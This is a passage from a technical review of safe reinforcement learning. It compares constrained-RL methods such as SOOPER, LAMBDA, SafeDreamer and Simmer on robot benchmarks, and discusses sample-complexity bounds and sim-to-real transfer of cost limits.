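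Violations during training depend as much on the task as on the method. None of the four methods exceeded the limit on Humanoid Height or Walker Pathway, where unconstrained PPO also ended within it. All four noticeably exceeded it on Point Push and Point Circle. Tomilin and colleagues explain that in these two tasks the agent must discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them.

### Barriers and stricter early limits

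SAC-LB, one of the methods that Eckel and colleagues tested, replaces the learned multiplier with a smoothed *log barrier*, a penalty that grows steeply as the cost approaches the limit. It needs no prior knowledge of the environment. On the two hardest Circle2D levels, its final policies had an average cost of exactly zero over 100 test episodes. But its cost rate during training was 0.11, or about 110,000 unsafe steps in a run of a million. That is 5.5 unsafe steps per episode, above the limit of 5.

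These violations also occurred later in training. At the hardest level, SAC-LB's EMCC rose from 0.45 in the first third of training to 0.56 in the last. Eckel and colleagues suggest that methods that reuse stored experience, as SAC-LB does, keep exploring dangerous regions throughout training. SAC-LB was still not reliably safe at the end. On Safety-Gymnasium's circle task, its final cost was 120, against a limit of 25.

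Sootla and colleagues noticed that agents with lower safety limits usually had a smaller burst of violations at the start of training. Their method, *Simmer*, therefore starts with a stricter limit than necessary and relaxes it as the agent learns. On Safety Gym tasks, for example, the limit rises from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Two versions of Simmer adjust the schedule automatically, tightening the limit again if violations increase. One uses a controller that follows a planned schedule, and the other learns when to move between limits.

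Simmer also adds a *safety state* to the agent's observations, which records how much of the cost limit remains in the current episode. Suppose a robot can reach the same spot by a path that crosses a hazard or by one that avoids it. From there, a shortcut through another hazard may keep the robot within the cost limit only if it took the safe path. A policy that observes only the robot's current surroundings can't distinguish the two cases.

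On a pendulum swing-up task, both automatic versions had an initial burst of unsafe episodes but then kept the number low, and lower than the same learner did without a schedule. In Safety Gym, Sootla and colleagues combined Simmer with the PID Lagrangian method. Over five seeds, the combination achieved about the same return as PID alone and generally had a lower cost rate. It needed more data because the agent in effect learns a series of policies, one for each limit.

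The designer doesn't have to know where the hazards are, but the task must be solvable under every limit in the schedule. Sootla and colleagues call an initial burst of violations inevitable with this approach. A lower starting limit makes the burst smaller, but they see no way to remove it without assuming more about the environment. The safety state is also not dependable on its own, since PPO-Sauté, which is built around the same idea, was the least reliable constrained method in CRAX.

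### Starting from a safe policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that avoids the initial burst of violations by making much stronger assumptions. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy, the *prior*, that already meets the cost limit but earns little reward. It also needs a *calibrated* model of the environment, meaning one whose stated uncertainty is wide enough to include what really happens. In practice, the uncertainty is the disagreement between several neural networks trained to predict the next state.

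Before each action, SOOPER makes a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come in the episode if the agent takes the action and then hands over to the prior policy. It adds this estimate to the cost so far. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost so far is 12. If the estimate is 10, the total is 22 and the agent may take the action. If the estimate is 14, the total is 26 and the prior policy takes over. Uncertainty raises the estimate, so the agent hands over earlier in unfamiliar situations.

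The agent improves by practising inside the learned model, where it can try dangerous actions without causing harm. A practice episode ends whenever the prior would have taken over, and the agent then receives only the modest reward that the prior is expected to earn. This gives it an incentive to find policies that avoid the handover, and in tests the prior took over less and less often.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks with five seeds each, using priors trained under different physics from the test. The highest average cost at any point in training, with each average taken over 128 episodes, stayed within the limit on all five tasks. SOOPER also stayed within the limit on a Safety Gym task when its prior came from a fixed set of 2 million recorded steps, and on the five tasks when they added random disturbances to the robot's actions. This record is much better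 than that of the Lagrangian methods, but the constraint is still on expected cost, so it doesn't rule out unsafe steps.

The prior prevents accidents and can also help agents learn. Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal in a navigation task, which made it harder to find. Agents that started from the prior learned the task, while agents that learned from scratch, protected by a prior or a simple braking rule, did not learn it within 200 episodes.

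ActSafe, a 2025 method from some of the same researchers, also guarantees safety during learning. According to Wendl and colleagues, the agent first ignores the task and collects data to improve its model. As the model improves, more policies can be certified as safe, and the agent later chooses one of these that earns a high reward. The initial model must be good enough to certify at least one policy. The guarantee covers safety and the quality of the final policy, but not the reward during exploration, which may be very low.

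Both methods are only as safe as what they start with. SOOPER's prior policy has to work in any situation where the agent hands over to it, and a policy that drives carefully from a standing start may not help when the car is already speeding towards a wall. Training the prior in a simulator moves the early violations into the simulator, and training it on recorded data may rely on accidents that have already happened.

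## Measured sample counts

SOOPER avoids the early burst of violations by starting from a policy that is already safe. An agent without such a policy has to meet some hazards, but it should meet fewer of them if it learns in fewer steps. Researchers call a method that learns from little experience *sample-efficient*, and the term can refer to three quantities:

- the number of steps until the policy earns a good return;
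- the number of steps until the policy is feasible;
- the number of unsafe steps along the way.

These counts can rank methods differently. A robot that stands still may be feasible from the first step, so the second count means little without the first. The third depends on the cost rate as well as the length of training. Suppose one method learns a task in 1 million steps at a cost rate of 0.1, and another needs 4 million steps at a rate of 0.01. The first method learns faster but takes 100,000 unsafe steps, compared with 40,000 for the second.

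### Step budgets in robot time

The large benchmarks fix the number of steps in advance and compare methods at the end. The table converts the step counts from Safety Gym (Ray and colleagues) and CRAX (Tomilin and colleagues) into time on a single robot, using CRAX's step lengths of 0.008 seconds for Point and 0.05 seconds for Ant and Spider. The last column gives the total cost if the average cost per 1,000-step episode equals the limit of 25.

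| Budget | Steps | Time at 0.008 s per step | Time at 0.05 s per step | Total cost at a rate of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, Point and Car | 10 million | 22 hours | 5.8 days | 250,000 |
| Safety Gym, Doggo | 100 million | 9 days | 58 days | 2.5 million |
| CRAX | 500 million | 46 days | 289 days | 12.5 million |

The total cost in Safety Gym is the number of unsafe steps. In CRAX it is only a rough guide to that number, because some costs are graded and episodes last from 200 to 2,000 steps. The times leave out charging, repairs and carrying the robot back to its starting position. Even without these, a CRAX run for the Spider would take a real robot most of a year.

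An experiment's step budget can exceed the number of steps a task requires. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian's return on Ant Velocity levelled off after about 1 million steps, or 14 hours of robot time. Harder tasks take much longer, and a fair comparison of methods requires a budget large enough for the slowest task.

### Three ways to use experience

PPO, TRPO and CPO are *on-policy* methods. They collect a batch of steps with the current policy, use it to improve the policy, and then discard it. They need fresh data because they estimate how a small change to the current policy would affect its return and cost, and older steps came from a different policy. Safety Gym's batches are 30,000 steps, so a run of 10 million steps gives only about 333 chances to adjust the multiplier, one per batch.

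An *off-policy* method such as SAC stores its steps in a *replay buffer*. Each entry records a situation, the action taken, the reward and cost, and the next situation. The method uses these entries to train a network that predicts the future return and cost of any action. It can learn from the same entry many times, because an old collision is still good evidence of what happens when the robot drives into a pillar. The predictions are less reliable for actions that the buffer hardly covers.

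A *model-based* method also learns to predict what happens next. It can then practise inside the learned model, as SOOPER does, or use the model to compare possible actions before choosing one. Both take computing time but no real steps. However, the agent may exploit mistakes in the model, for example by planning a route through a hazard that the model wrongly predicts is safe floor.

Ray and colleagues expected both kinds of reuse to matter for safety, because an agent that neither stores its experience nor learns a model has to keep having accidents to keep learning about them. However, reuse does not guarantee fewer accidents. In one of Eckel and colleagues' comparisons, the Lagrangian version of SAC was unsafe about twice as often during training as the on-policy TRPO version.

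### Planning a few steps ahead

The largest reported saving comes from a planner. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, had the robot choose each action as follows:

1. Train four or five neural networks on the recorded steps to predict the next state, and a separate classifier to recognise unsafe states.
2. Draw 500 random sequences of eight actions.
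3. Predict the outcome of each sequence with every network. Average the predicted rewards, but count a step as unsafe if any one network predicts an unsafe state.
4. Keep the 12 safe sequences with the highest reward. If no sequence is safe, keep the 12 with the lowest cost.
5. Draw new sequences similar to those 12, and repeat for up to eight rounds.
6. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, then plan again from the new state.

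On the easier Point Goal task, the planner converged after about 10,000 steps, half of which were random actions to gather initial data. TRPO-Lagrangian needed about 4 million. The paper describes this as a 40-fold reduction, but its counts imply a 400-fold one. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO both used batches of 30,000 steps, so the planner had converged before either would have completed its first batch.

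Liu and colleagues also tested two planners that used the same learned models but subtracted a large penalty for predicted violations instead of discarding unsafe sequences. One refined its sequences over several rounds, and the other picked the best of 5,000 random ones. The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Discards unsafe sequences | Penalty, refined sequences | Penalty, random sequences |
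|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, easier | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point Goal, harder | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car Goal, easier | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car Goal, harder | 96 | 578 | 509 |

All three planners learned quickly, so most of the saving in steps came from the model. The planners differed in violations because they treated cost differently. When a robot is close to a hazard, most of its candidate sequences may be unsafe. A planner that only penalises unsafe sequences can still average some of them into its next round, which pulls the search towards the hazard. Discarding them slightly reduced return.

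The model-free methods had a cost limit of 10 per episode. If TRPO-Lagrangian had incurred exactly that cost in every 1,000-step episode, its 4 million steps would have contained 40,000 violations. With stricter limits, the returns of TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO fell sharply on the harder Point task, and both methods had difficulty matching the planner's return at a similarly low cost.

Part of the advantage may come from the inputs. Liu and colleagues replaced the usual lidar readings with each object's relative coordinates and removed some noisy sensor data, which made the robot's surroundings easier to predict. The planner also computes far more per step. With four networks, it makes up to 128,000 predictions (500 sequences × 8 actions × 8 rounds × 4 networks) before each action, and a physical robot would have to wait for them.

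### LAMBDA: learning from imagined steps

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, a method that moves the computing from the moment of action to the time between episodes. Its only input is a camera image of 64 by 64 pixels. LAMBDA learns a *world model*, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change and what the reward and cost will be. An ordinary policy network then trains on sequences that the model generates. For every real episode of 1,000 steps, LAMBDA trains on about 12 million generated steps.

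LAMBDA guards against errors in its model by drawing five plausible versions of it and using the highest predicted return and the highest predicted cost. If the five versions predict costs of 12, 18, 20, 22 and 27, LAMBDA uses 27 and treats the policy as over the limit of 25. The optimistic return estimate encourages the agent to try new things, while the pessimistic cost estimate keeps it away from behaviour that might be unsafe.

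A study by As and colleagues compared the methods on six Safety Gym tasks after every method had taken 1 million steps on three of the tasks and 2 million on the other three. The table gives averages as percentages of unconstrained PPO's scores. The second column leaves out the Doggo task.

| Method | Return, six tasks | Return without Doggo | Excess cost, six tasks | Cost rate, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
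| LAMBDA | 153% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| CPO | 70% | 98% | 39% | 64% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11% | 38% | 5% | 40% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −1% | 17% | 8% | 41% |

LAMBDA was the only method that stayed within the limit on all six tasks. Its average return, 153% of PPO's, is misleading because it includes Doggo, where PPO had barely begun to learn. LAMBDA scored 5.9 there, 5.4 times PPO's score of about 1.1. On the other five tasks, LAMBDA earned about twice as much as TRPO-Lagrangian but less than CPO, which exceeded the limit on all five.

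During training, LAMBDA's cost rate per step was slightly higher than those of the Lagrangian methods. On five of the six tasks it was above 0.025, so the average training episode exceeded the limit. On the easier Point Goal task, its rate of 0.034 means 34,000 unsafe steps in a million. TRPO-Lagrangian had about 28,500 over the same million steps, but with less than half the return. LAMBDA reduces the total number of accidents only because it can stop training sooner. A full Safety Gym run of 10 million steps at a rate of 0.025 has 250,000 unsafe steps, about seven times as many as LAMBDA's 34,000.

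LAMBDA failed to push a box to a goal, with a return of only 0.3. The box blocked its camera's view of the goal, whereas the other methods used a simulated lidar that detects objects through obstacles. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA learned the task safely. LAMBDA's inputs therefore put it at a disadvantage in this comparison, unlike the simplified inputs of Liu and colleagues' planner.

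### SafeDreamer and stricter limits

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) compared several model-based methods on five camera-based tasks after 2 million steps, with five runs each. The cost limit was 2, or 0.2% of steps, instead of the usual 25. The SafeDreamer method combines a newer world model with a Lagrangian method. The version that trains its policy on imagined steps earned about the same return as LAMBDA, with 94.3% less cost.

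Part of that gap may be due to tuning. Huang and colleagues lowered LAMBDA's cost limit but kept the starting values of its multiplier and penalty. LAMBDA's designers had chosen those values for a limit of 25, and they advise retuning them for new safety tasks.

SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, an unconstrained method, so comparing the two shows how much the constraint reduces return when the underlying learner is the same. In a racing game where skidding has a cost, SafeDreamer had a return of 763 and a cost of 0.04, compared with 775 and 580 for DreamerV3. SafeDreamer reached nearly zero cost within 200,000 steps. On a harder track with barriers, it took about 1.5 million steps to reach nearly zero cost, and its return was 21% lower than DreamerV3's.

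Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the real simulator instead of a learned model, so its predictions were perfect. It still struggled to stay safe on a task with moving obstacles because it looked only 15 steps ahead and had no estimate of the cost beyond that. SafeDreamer adds a network that predicts that later cost.

All three model-based methods need unsafe examples, since each learns from experience which situations are unsafe. These examples become rare as the agent improves, and a classifier that labels everything safe can then look very accurate. Liu and colleagues therefore capped the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in training, while LAMBDA gives unsafe steps extra weight. Huang and colleagues found that extra weight could also help reduce cost in SafeDreamer.

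### Why SAC and PPO came out level in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy learning by training PPO-Lagrangian and a Lagrangian version of SAC on four CRAX tasks. SAC-Lagrangian had a higher return on Humanoid Height (4,988 against 2,719) and a slightly higher one on Reacher Reach. PPO-Lagrangian had higher returns on Point Goal and Ant Velocity. SAC-Lagrangian's costs on those two tasks were only 5.4 and 0.4, well below the limit, so an overly conservative multiplier may explain its lower returns better than data reuse does.

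This test cannot show which method learns from less experience, because both trained for 500 million steps. If SAC had reached a good policy after 2 million steps and PPO after 200 million, their final scores could have been the same.

The set-up also limited how much SAC could reuse past data. Its buffer held the latest million steps, or 0.2% of the run. With 2,048 simulated robots acting at once, that is about 488 steps from each, less than half of a typical episode. SAC used each stored step 16 times on average and PPO went over each batch six times, so SAC reused its data less than three times as much as PPO did. These choices suit a fast simulator, but an experimenter with one physical robot would keep every step and train on it much more heavily.

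CRAX measures learning speed by *reward efficiency*, which compares a method's average return over the whole of training with the best final return. P3O led overall, but results varied widely by task. FOCOPS learned fastest on Reacher Reach, Point Goal and Point Push but barely learned on Spider Lift, Walker Pathway and Humanoid Velocity.

However, the score is too coarse for small sample budgets. A method that jumped from zero to the best final return after 5 million steps would score 0.99, and one that did so after 10,000 steps would score 0.99998. The second would need 1/500 as many steps but score only about 0.01 higher. Reward efficiency also counts in full any return earned while the policy is over the cost limit.

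### Cheap simulated steps and scarce real ones

Safety-Gymnasium runs on ordinary processors and peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second in Tomilin and colleagues' tests. CRAX runs thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics processor (GPU) and reached about 340,000 steps per second with the humanoid and about 1 million with Point and Ant. At that speed, one second of computing produces over two hours of experience for Point and nearly 14 hours for Ant. The Ant's 289 days of robot time take a little over eight minutes to simulate, not counting learning time.

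When a simulator produces steps this quickly, a method that needs fewer steps can still take longer to train. A full run of PPO on Reacher Reach took 13 minutes for 500 million steps. SAC took 41 minutes because it spent more time learning from each step. LAMBDA needed about 18 hours for 1 million steps, although it used an older GPU and had to process images. A designer who plans to train entirely in simulation may therefore get a good policy sooner from a method that needs more steps. CRAX's experiments left out model-based methods, so they don't show whether such methods would still perform best if every method had plenty of steps.

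On a physical robot the priorities are reversed, because a faster GPU does not make the robot move faster and each mistake can damage something. As and colleagues estimate that LAMBDA's million steps with the Point robot would take about half an hour in real life. That is probably too low, because it counts one tick of the simulator's clock per step and Safety Gym often runs several. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the robot would spend most of the 18 hours waiting for the computer.

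Training on many robots at once would collect data faster. If 2,048 real Ants shared a 500-million-step run, each would walk for only about 3.4 hours. Together they would still take 500 million steps, so at the same cost rate they would have as many accidents as one robot walking for 289 days.

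## Mathematical bounds on the samples needed

Sample counts from experiments depend on the task, the settings and chance, whereas a *sample-complexity theorem* covers every environment of a given kind. An *upper bound* guarantees that a particular algorithm finds a good policy within a certain number of samples, except with a small probability $\delta$. A *lower bound* guarantees that every algorithm needs at least a certain number of samples in the hardest environments of that kind. If the two bounds match, no algorithm can have a better worst case, except by the constant and logarithmic factors that such formulas leave out.

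### Relaxed and strict feasibility

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves bounds for CMDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The learner has a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Reward and cost lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so with a discount factor of $\gamma$ neither discounted total can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

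The learner must find a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best feasible policy's. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the policy's expected cost may exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$, while under *strict feasibility* it may not exceed the limit at all. The choice can matter in practice. In CRAX, for example, allowing costs to exceed the limit by up to 4 would have turned all of P3O's failures into successes.

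In the two-route grid-world, taking the short route adds 4 to the return and 1 to the cost, and the cost limit is 0.25. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.04, the agent must take the short route in at least 24% of episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return possible under that limit. Relaxed feasibility allows up to 29%, but strict feasibility allows only 25%, so the range of acceptable rates is one-fifth as wide.

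Up to constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples needed are

$$\text{relaxed: }\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\qquad\qquad\text{strict: }\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the *Slater constant*, the margin by which the safest possible policy stays below the cost limit. In the two-route example it is 0.25, because the long route has zero cost. The relaxed bound equals the best possible bound for an unconstrained problem, so in the worst case a constraint with a small allowance for violations requires essentially no extra samples. For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so the extra samples are unavoidable.

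The extra factor comes from the safety margin that a strict learner has to leave itself:

1. The learner's cost estimates contain errors, so it must aim below the real limit by some amount $\Delta$ that covers them.
2. Aiming lower reduces the return. One way to cut the best policy's cost by $\Delta$ is to replace it with the safest policy in a share $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes. Each replacement loses at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ of return, so the average loss is at most $\Delta/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$.
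3. To keep that loss within $\varepsilon$, the learner needs $\Delta$ to be no more than about $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$.
4. Estimating a cost to within $\Delta$ takes about $1/((1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2)$ samples for each state and action. Substituting the value of $\Delta$ from step 3 gives the strict bound.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a margin of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the learner must estimate the cost to within about 0.01 but the return only to within 1.

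The strict bound is $1/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2)$ times the relaxed one, or $10{,}000/\zeta^2$ times at $\gamma=0.99$. The table also lists the strict bound for a grid with 25 states and four actions, with $\varepsilon=1$. The relaxed bound for the same grid is 100 million samples.

| Margin $\zeta$ | Strict bound divided by relaxed bound | Samples under the strict formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100, the largest possible | 1 | 100 million |
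| 10 | 100 | 10 billion |
| 2.5 | 1,600 | 160 billion |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 trillion |

At this discount, the usual benchmark cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps leaves a margin of at most about 2.5, even if the safest policy has no cost. None of these figures is a practical estimate. The constants in the proof would multiply them by more than 100,000, but Xiong and colleagues' experiment on a 25-state grid took 20,000 episodes.

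A robot in the real world has no generative model, since it can't jump to any state it wants to test. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) drops this assumption. Its learner plays out whole episodes of $H$ steps and needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ of them for relaxed feasibility and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for strict. The strict requirement is larger by a factor of $(H/\zeta)^2$, which is again 1,600 for 1,000-step episodes and a margin of 25. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives upper bounds that grow in proportion to the number of constraints in the relaxed case and to its cube in the strict case, so three constraints raise them by factors of 3 and 27.

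"Strict" describes only the policy the learner returns at the end. Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm returns a mixture of all its training policies, so some individual policies may break the limit. The learner may also sample any number of unsafe actions during training.

### Keeping every policy feasible during learning

Guarantees that hold during learning typically need extra assumptions, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). The usual assumption, as in SOOPER, is that a feasible starting policy, or *baseline*, is available.

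*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) analyses a learner that mixes a baseline with the policies it wants to try. Suppose the limit is 25, the baseline's cost is 20, and the learner can only be sure that a new policy's cost is at most 45. Before each episode, the learner randomly chooses between the two, using the baseline with probability $(45-25)/(45-20)=0.8$, which keeps the expected cost at or below 25. If the baseline's cost were 24, the learner could try the new policy in only one episode in 21 on average. The guarantee averages over the random choice, so an episode that uses the new policy can have an expected cost of 45.

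The price of this caution appears as *regret*, the total return that the learner loses over $T$ episodes compared with using the best feasible policy throughout. If the baseline beats the limit by $\sigma$, a direct use of mixing has regret of about $\sqrt T/\sigma$. Zuo and Stradi reduced this to

$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\zeta}+\frac{1}{\sigma\zeta}$$

by having the learner first search, still within the limit, for a baseline with at least half the largest possible margin. With a million episodes, $\sigma=0.01$ and $\zeta=0.1$, the formula falls from 100,000 to 11,000.

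They also proved that no algorithm with the same guarantee can do better in the worst case. The term $1/(\sigma\zeta)$ arises because a small starting margin limits how often the learner can experiment. Suppose one of two rewarding actions is unsafe and the learner doesn't know which. It can try them in only about a fraction $\sigma/\zeta$ of episodes, and each try gives information proportional to $\zeta^2$. The information per episode is therefore proportional to $\sigma\zeta$, so the learner needs about $1/(\sigma\zeta)$ episodes to tell the actions apart.

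These results rely on tables of states and actions. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, studied policies with adjustable parameters, such as network weights, using a log barrier, as SAC-LB does. The learner maximises

$$J_r+\eta\,\log(d-J_c)$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the policy's expected return and cost, $d$ is the limit and $\eta$ is a small positive number. In effect, the learner has a penalty multiplier of $\eta/(d-J_c)$. With $\eta=1$, the multiplier is 0.1 when the cost is 10 below the limit and 10 when it is 0.1 below.

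A barrier alone doesn't stop a large update from taking the policy past the limit, and SAC-LB exceeded its limit during training. Ni and Kamgarpour start from a known feasible policy, estimate its distance from the limit pessimistically, and make each update small enough to stay within the limit. With high probability, every policy in training is then feasible.

The number of samples grows as $\varepsilon^{-6}$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, the learner needs an $\eta$ of about the same size, which lets policies come within a distance proportional to $\eta$ of the limit. Estimating the barrier's slope that close to the limit can take about $\eta^{-4}$ episodes per update, and the learner needs about $\eta^{-2}$ updates. For a comparable method that guarantees no violation only on average over training, the number of samples grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$. Halving the error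 therefore takes 64 times as many samples with the first method and 16 times as many with the second.

Besides a feasible start, the proof assumes that any policy close to a limit can be changed in some way that moves it away from that limit. Otherwise, policies could get so close to the limit that useful estimates would take an enormous number of samples. The policy must also stay random enough to keep exploring, and its network must be flexible enough to approximate the best policy. Common parameterisations fail the randomness condition as the policy becomes deterministic, unless the designer restricts their parameters.

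Even when all its assumptions hold, the full bound for one constraint includes a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-22}$, which is $10^{44}$ at a discount of 0.99. The bound is useful for judging how the sample count grows as the error shrinks, but not for estimating the count itself. In a grid-world test, the method stayed feasible without manual tuning of its step size, while two other methods needed that tuning. Ni and Kamgarpour left open whether safe exploration requires $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples or a better method could use fewer. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the barrier approach to learning from human feedback, with a similar guarantee and similar assumptions about the start and the region near the limit.

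Another option is to allow a few early violations. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) trains against a limit that starts out stricter than the real one and gradually relaxes, much as Simmer does. The total cost above the limit, counted so that safe episodes can't cancel out unsafe ones, stays nearly constant however long training lasts. However, the regret bound grows as $T^{5/6}$. For a million episodes, $T^{5/6}$ is 100,000, while $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

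### Bounds on unsafe steps

For a state-wise constraint, the bound instead limits how much violation the learner accumulates while it finds out what is unsafe. Xiong and colleagues measured violation as the amount by which each step's cost exceeds a threshold, added up over training. With $S$ states and $N$ steps, their algorithm's total grows in proportion to $\sqrt{SN}$, and they proved that no algorithm can improve on that growth in the worst case. With 25 states, the formula gives 5,000 after a million steps and 10,000 after four million, so the average violation per step halves. If every unsafe state's cost exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed amount, the total eventually almost stops growing, because the learner can recognise all the unsafe states.

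An unsafe action takes more tries to rule out when its danger appears only later and rarely. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many. If the action's own average cost is 0.1 over the threshold, the learner needs about $1/0.1^2=100$ tries. If the action is harmless in itself but leads, 1% of the time, to a dead end whose only action is 0.1 over the threshold, the learner needs about 100 visits to the dead end, and so about 10,000 tries of the original action. The paper's lower bounds show that some increase of this kind is unavoidable.

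More encouragingly, the same work shows that a constraint can make the rest of the problem easier by ruling out actions with unpredictable outcomes. If every safe policy has a perfectly predictable return, the learner's regret grows only about logarithmically with the number of episodes, after a fixed amount of regret from identifying the unsafe actions.

### Comparison with the experiments

The robot benchmarks don't meet the assumptions of these theorems. A simulated robot has continuous joint angles and speeds, and therefore infinitely many states, so a bound proportional to the number of states puts no finite limit on the samples needed. Some theorems use a linear model instead of a finite table of states, including *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025), which again assumes a known safe policy. Deep networks aren't linear, so these theorems don't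 cover them either.

The experiments can't verify the sample counts the formulas give, because nobody can tell when a learner is within $\varepsilon$ of a robot's best feasible return without knowing that return. A robot that learns in a million steps also doesn't refute a bound of a trillion steps, because the bound covers the hardest environments and most tasks have structure that makes them easier.

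Experiments support some of the theory's qualitative predictions, most clearly that a learner without prior knowledge can't avoid violations. Agents that learned from scratch had accidents on grids and on robots, while SOOPER, which starts from a safe policy, kept its average cost within the limit. The theory also predicts that thin margins make learning harder. When the limit is zero, even the safest policy has no margin, so the strict bound becomes infinite. GUARD's Lagrangian and CPO-type methods struggled to reach that limit, but this is weaker support, because the multiplier can't decrease under a zero limit, and that alone could explain the Lagrangian failures.

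Simmer's caution also means it needs more data. Whether violations become rarer with experience, however, depends on the algorithm. For example, SAC-LB's longest unsafe stretches grew longer during training at the hardest Circle2D level. This doesn't contradict the theorem Xiong and colleagues proved, because SAC-LB has no guarantee of that kind, but a designer can't assume their result applies to deep learners in general.

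## Tests in which the simulator changes after training

The benchmark results and bounds so far concern policies that act in the environment they learned in. A policy for a physical robot has to work outside that environment, where the floor may be more slippery or the motors weaker than in simulation. A *sim-to-sim test* imitates this change without a robot. The experimenter trains a policy in one simulator, alters the physics, and then measures the finished policy's return and cost in the altered simulator, which stands in for the real world. The experimenter can change one property at a time.

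Small changes to the simulator can easily push a constrained policy over its cost limit, because a well-trained policy tends to use most of the cost it is permitted. On CRAX's easiest Push task, FOCOPS had a cost of 24.4 against a limit of 25, so a 3% rise would have put it over. Such a policy may also depend on details of the simulation. A robot that has learned to brake just short of a hazard will slide into it if the floor has less grip.

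### How small errors in the dynamics add up

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give a formula for how much higher a policy's discounted cost can be in the real environment than in the simulator:

$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of a single step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The simulator's error in the starting state is $\varepsilon_0$, and $\varepsilon_T$ is its average error per step in predicting the next state. Both errors are *total variation distances*, meaning the largest difference between any event's probability in the simulator and its probability in the real environment. If the real robot slips on 0.1% of steps and the simulated one never does, but they are otherwise identical, $\varepsilon_T$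 is 0.001.

With a discount of 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the discounted cost can't exceed 100. An error of 0.001 per step can then add up to

$$100\times\frac{0.99\times0.001}{0.01}=9.9$$

The total is large because one wrong step can affect every later one. Suppose the simulated robot always stays on its path, while the real one has a 0.1% chance at each step of sliding into a ditch, where every later step is unsafe. The simulated cost is 0 and the real cost is about 9.0, so the bound is nearly exact in this case. An error of 0.001 in the starting state could add at most 0.1, because it occurs only once per episode.

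The usual benchmark cost limit of 25 is only about 2.5 when discounted. Even a policy with no cost in simulation is therefore certain to meet it only if the simulator's error is below about 0.00025 per step. Most errors do much less harm than the formula allows, because a robot that slips can usually recover.

The formula is also unhelpful for simulators without randomness. If the simulator puts the robot's foot a hundredth of a millimetre from where it really lands, the simulated and real positions never coincide, so the total variation distance is 1. The formula then gives 9,900, far above the highest possible cost. A useful bound for robots must account for how far the simulator's predictions are from the real outcomes.

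### Why domain randomization can fail

*Domain randomization* is the usual way to prepare a policy for an unknown environment. The designer trains one policy in many simulators with randomly chosen masses, frictions and motor strengths. In the constrained version, the policy must keep its average cost over these simulators within the limit.

A policy can keep that average within the limit and still be dangerous in one case. If its costs are 5, 15 and 55 on floors with high, medium and low friction, its average cost is exactly 25, which meets the limit. But on a real floor with low friction, its cost would be more than twice the limit.

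Domain randomization can also fail because all the simulators share an error. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) constructs an example in which every simulator is close to reality and the policy still exceeds the cost limit. The agent makes a single choice between a bold action and a cautious one. Either action can lead to a state where every later step has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or to a state where both are 0, but the bold action is more likely to lead to the first. The table shows the discounted costs for one version of the example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost limit of 59.4.

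| Action | Chance of the costly state, simulated | Simulated cost | Chance of the costly state, real | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60% | 59.4 | 70% | 69.3 |
| Cautious | 50% | 49.5 | 60% | 59.4 |

The agent learns the bold action, which is just within the limit in every simulator but well over it in reality. Mixing the simulators in different proportions doesn't help, because they all underestimate the danger by 10 percentage points.

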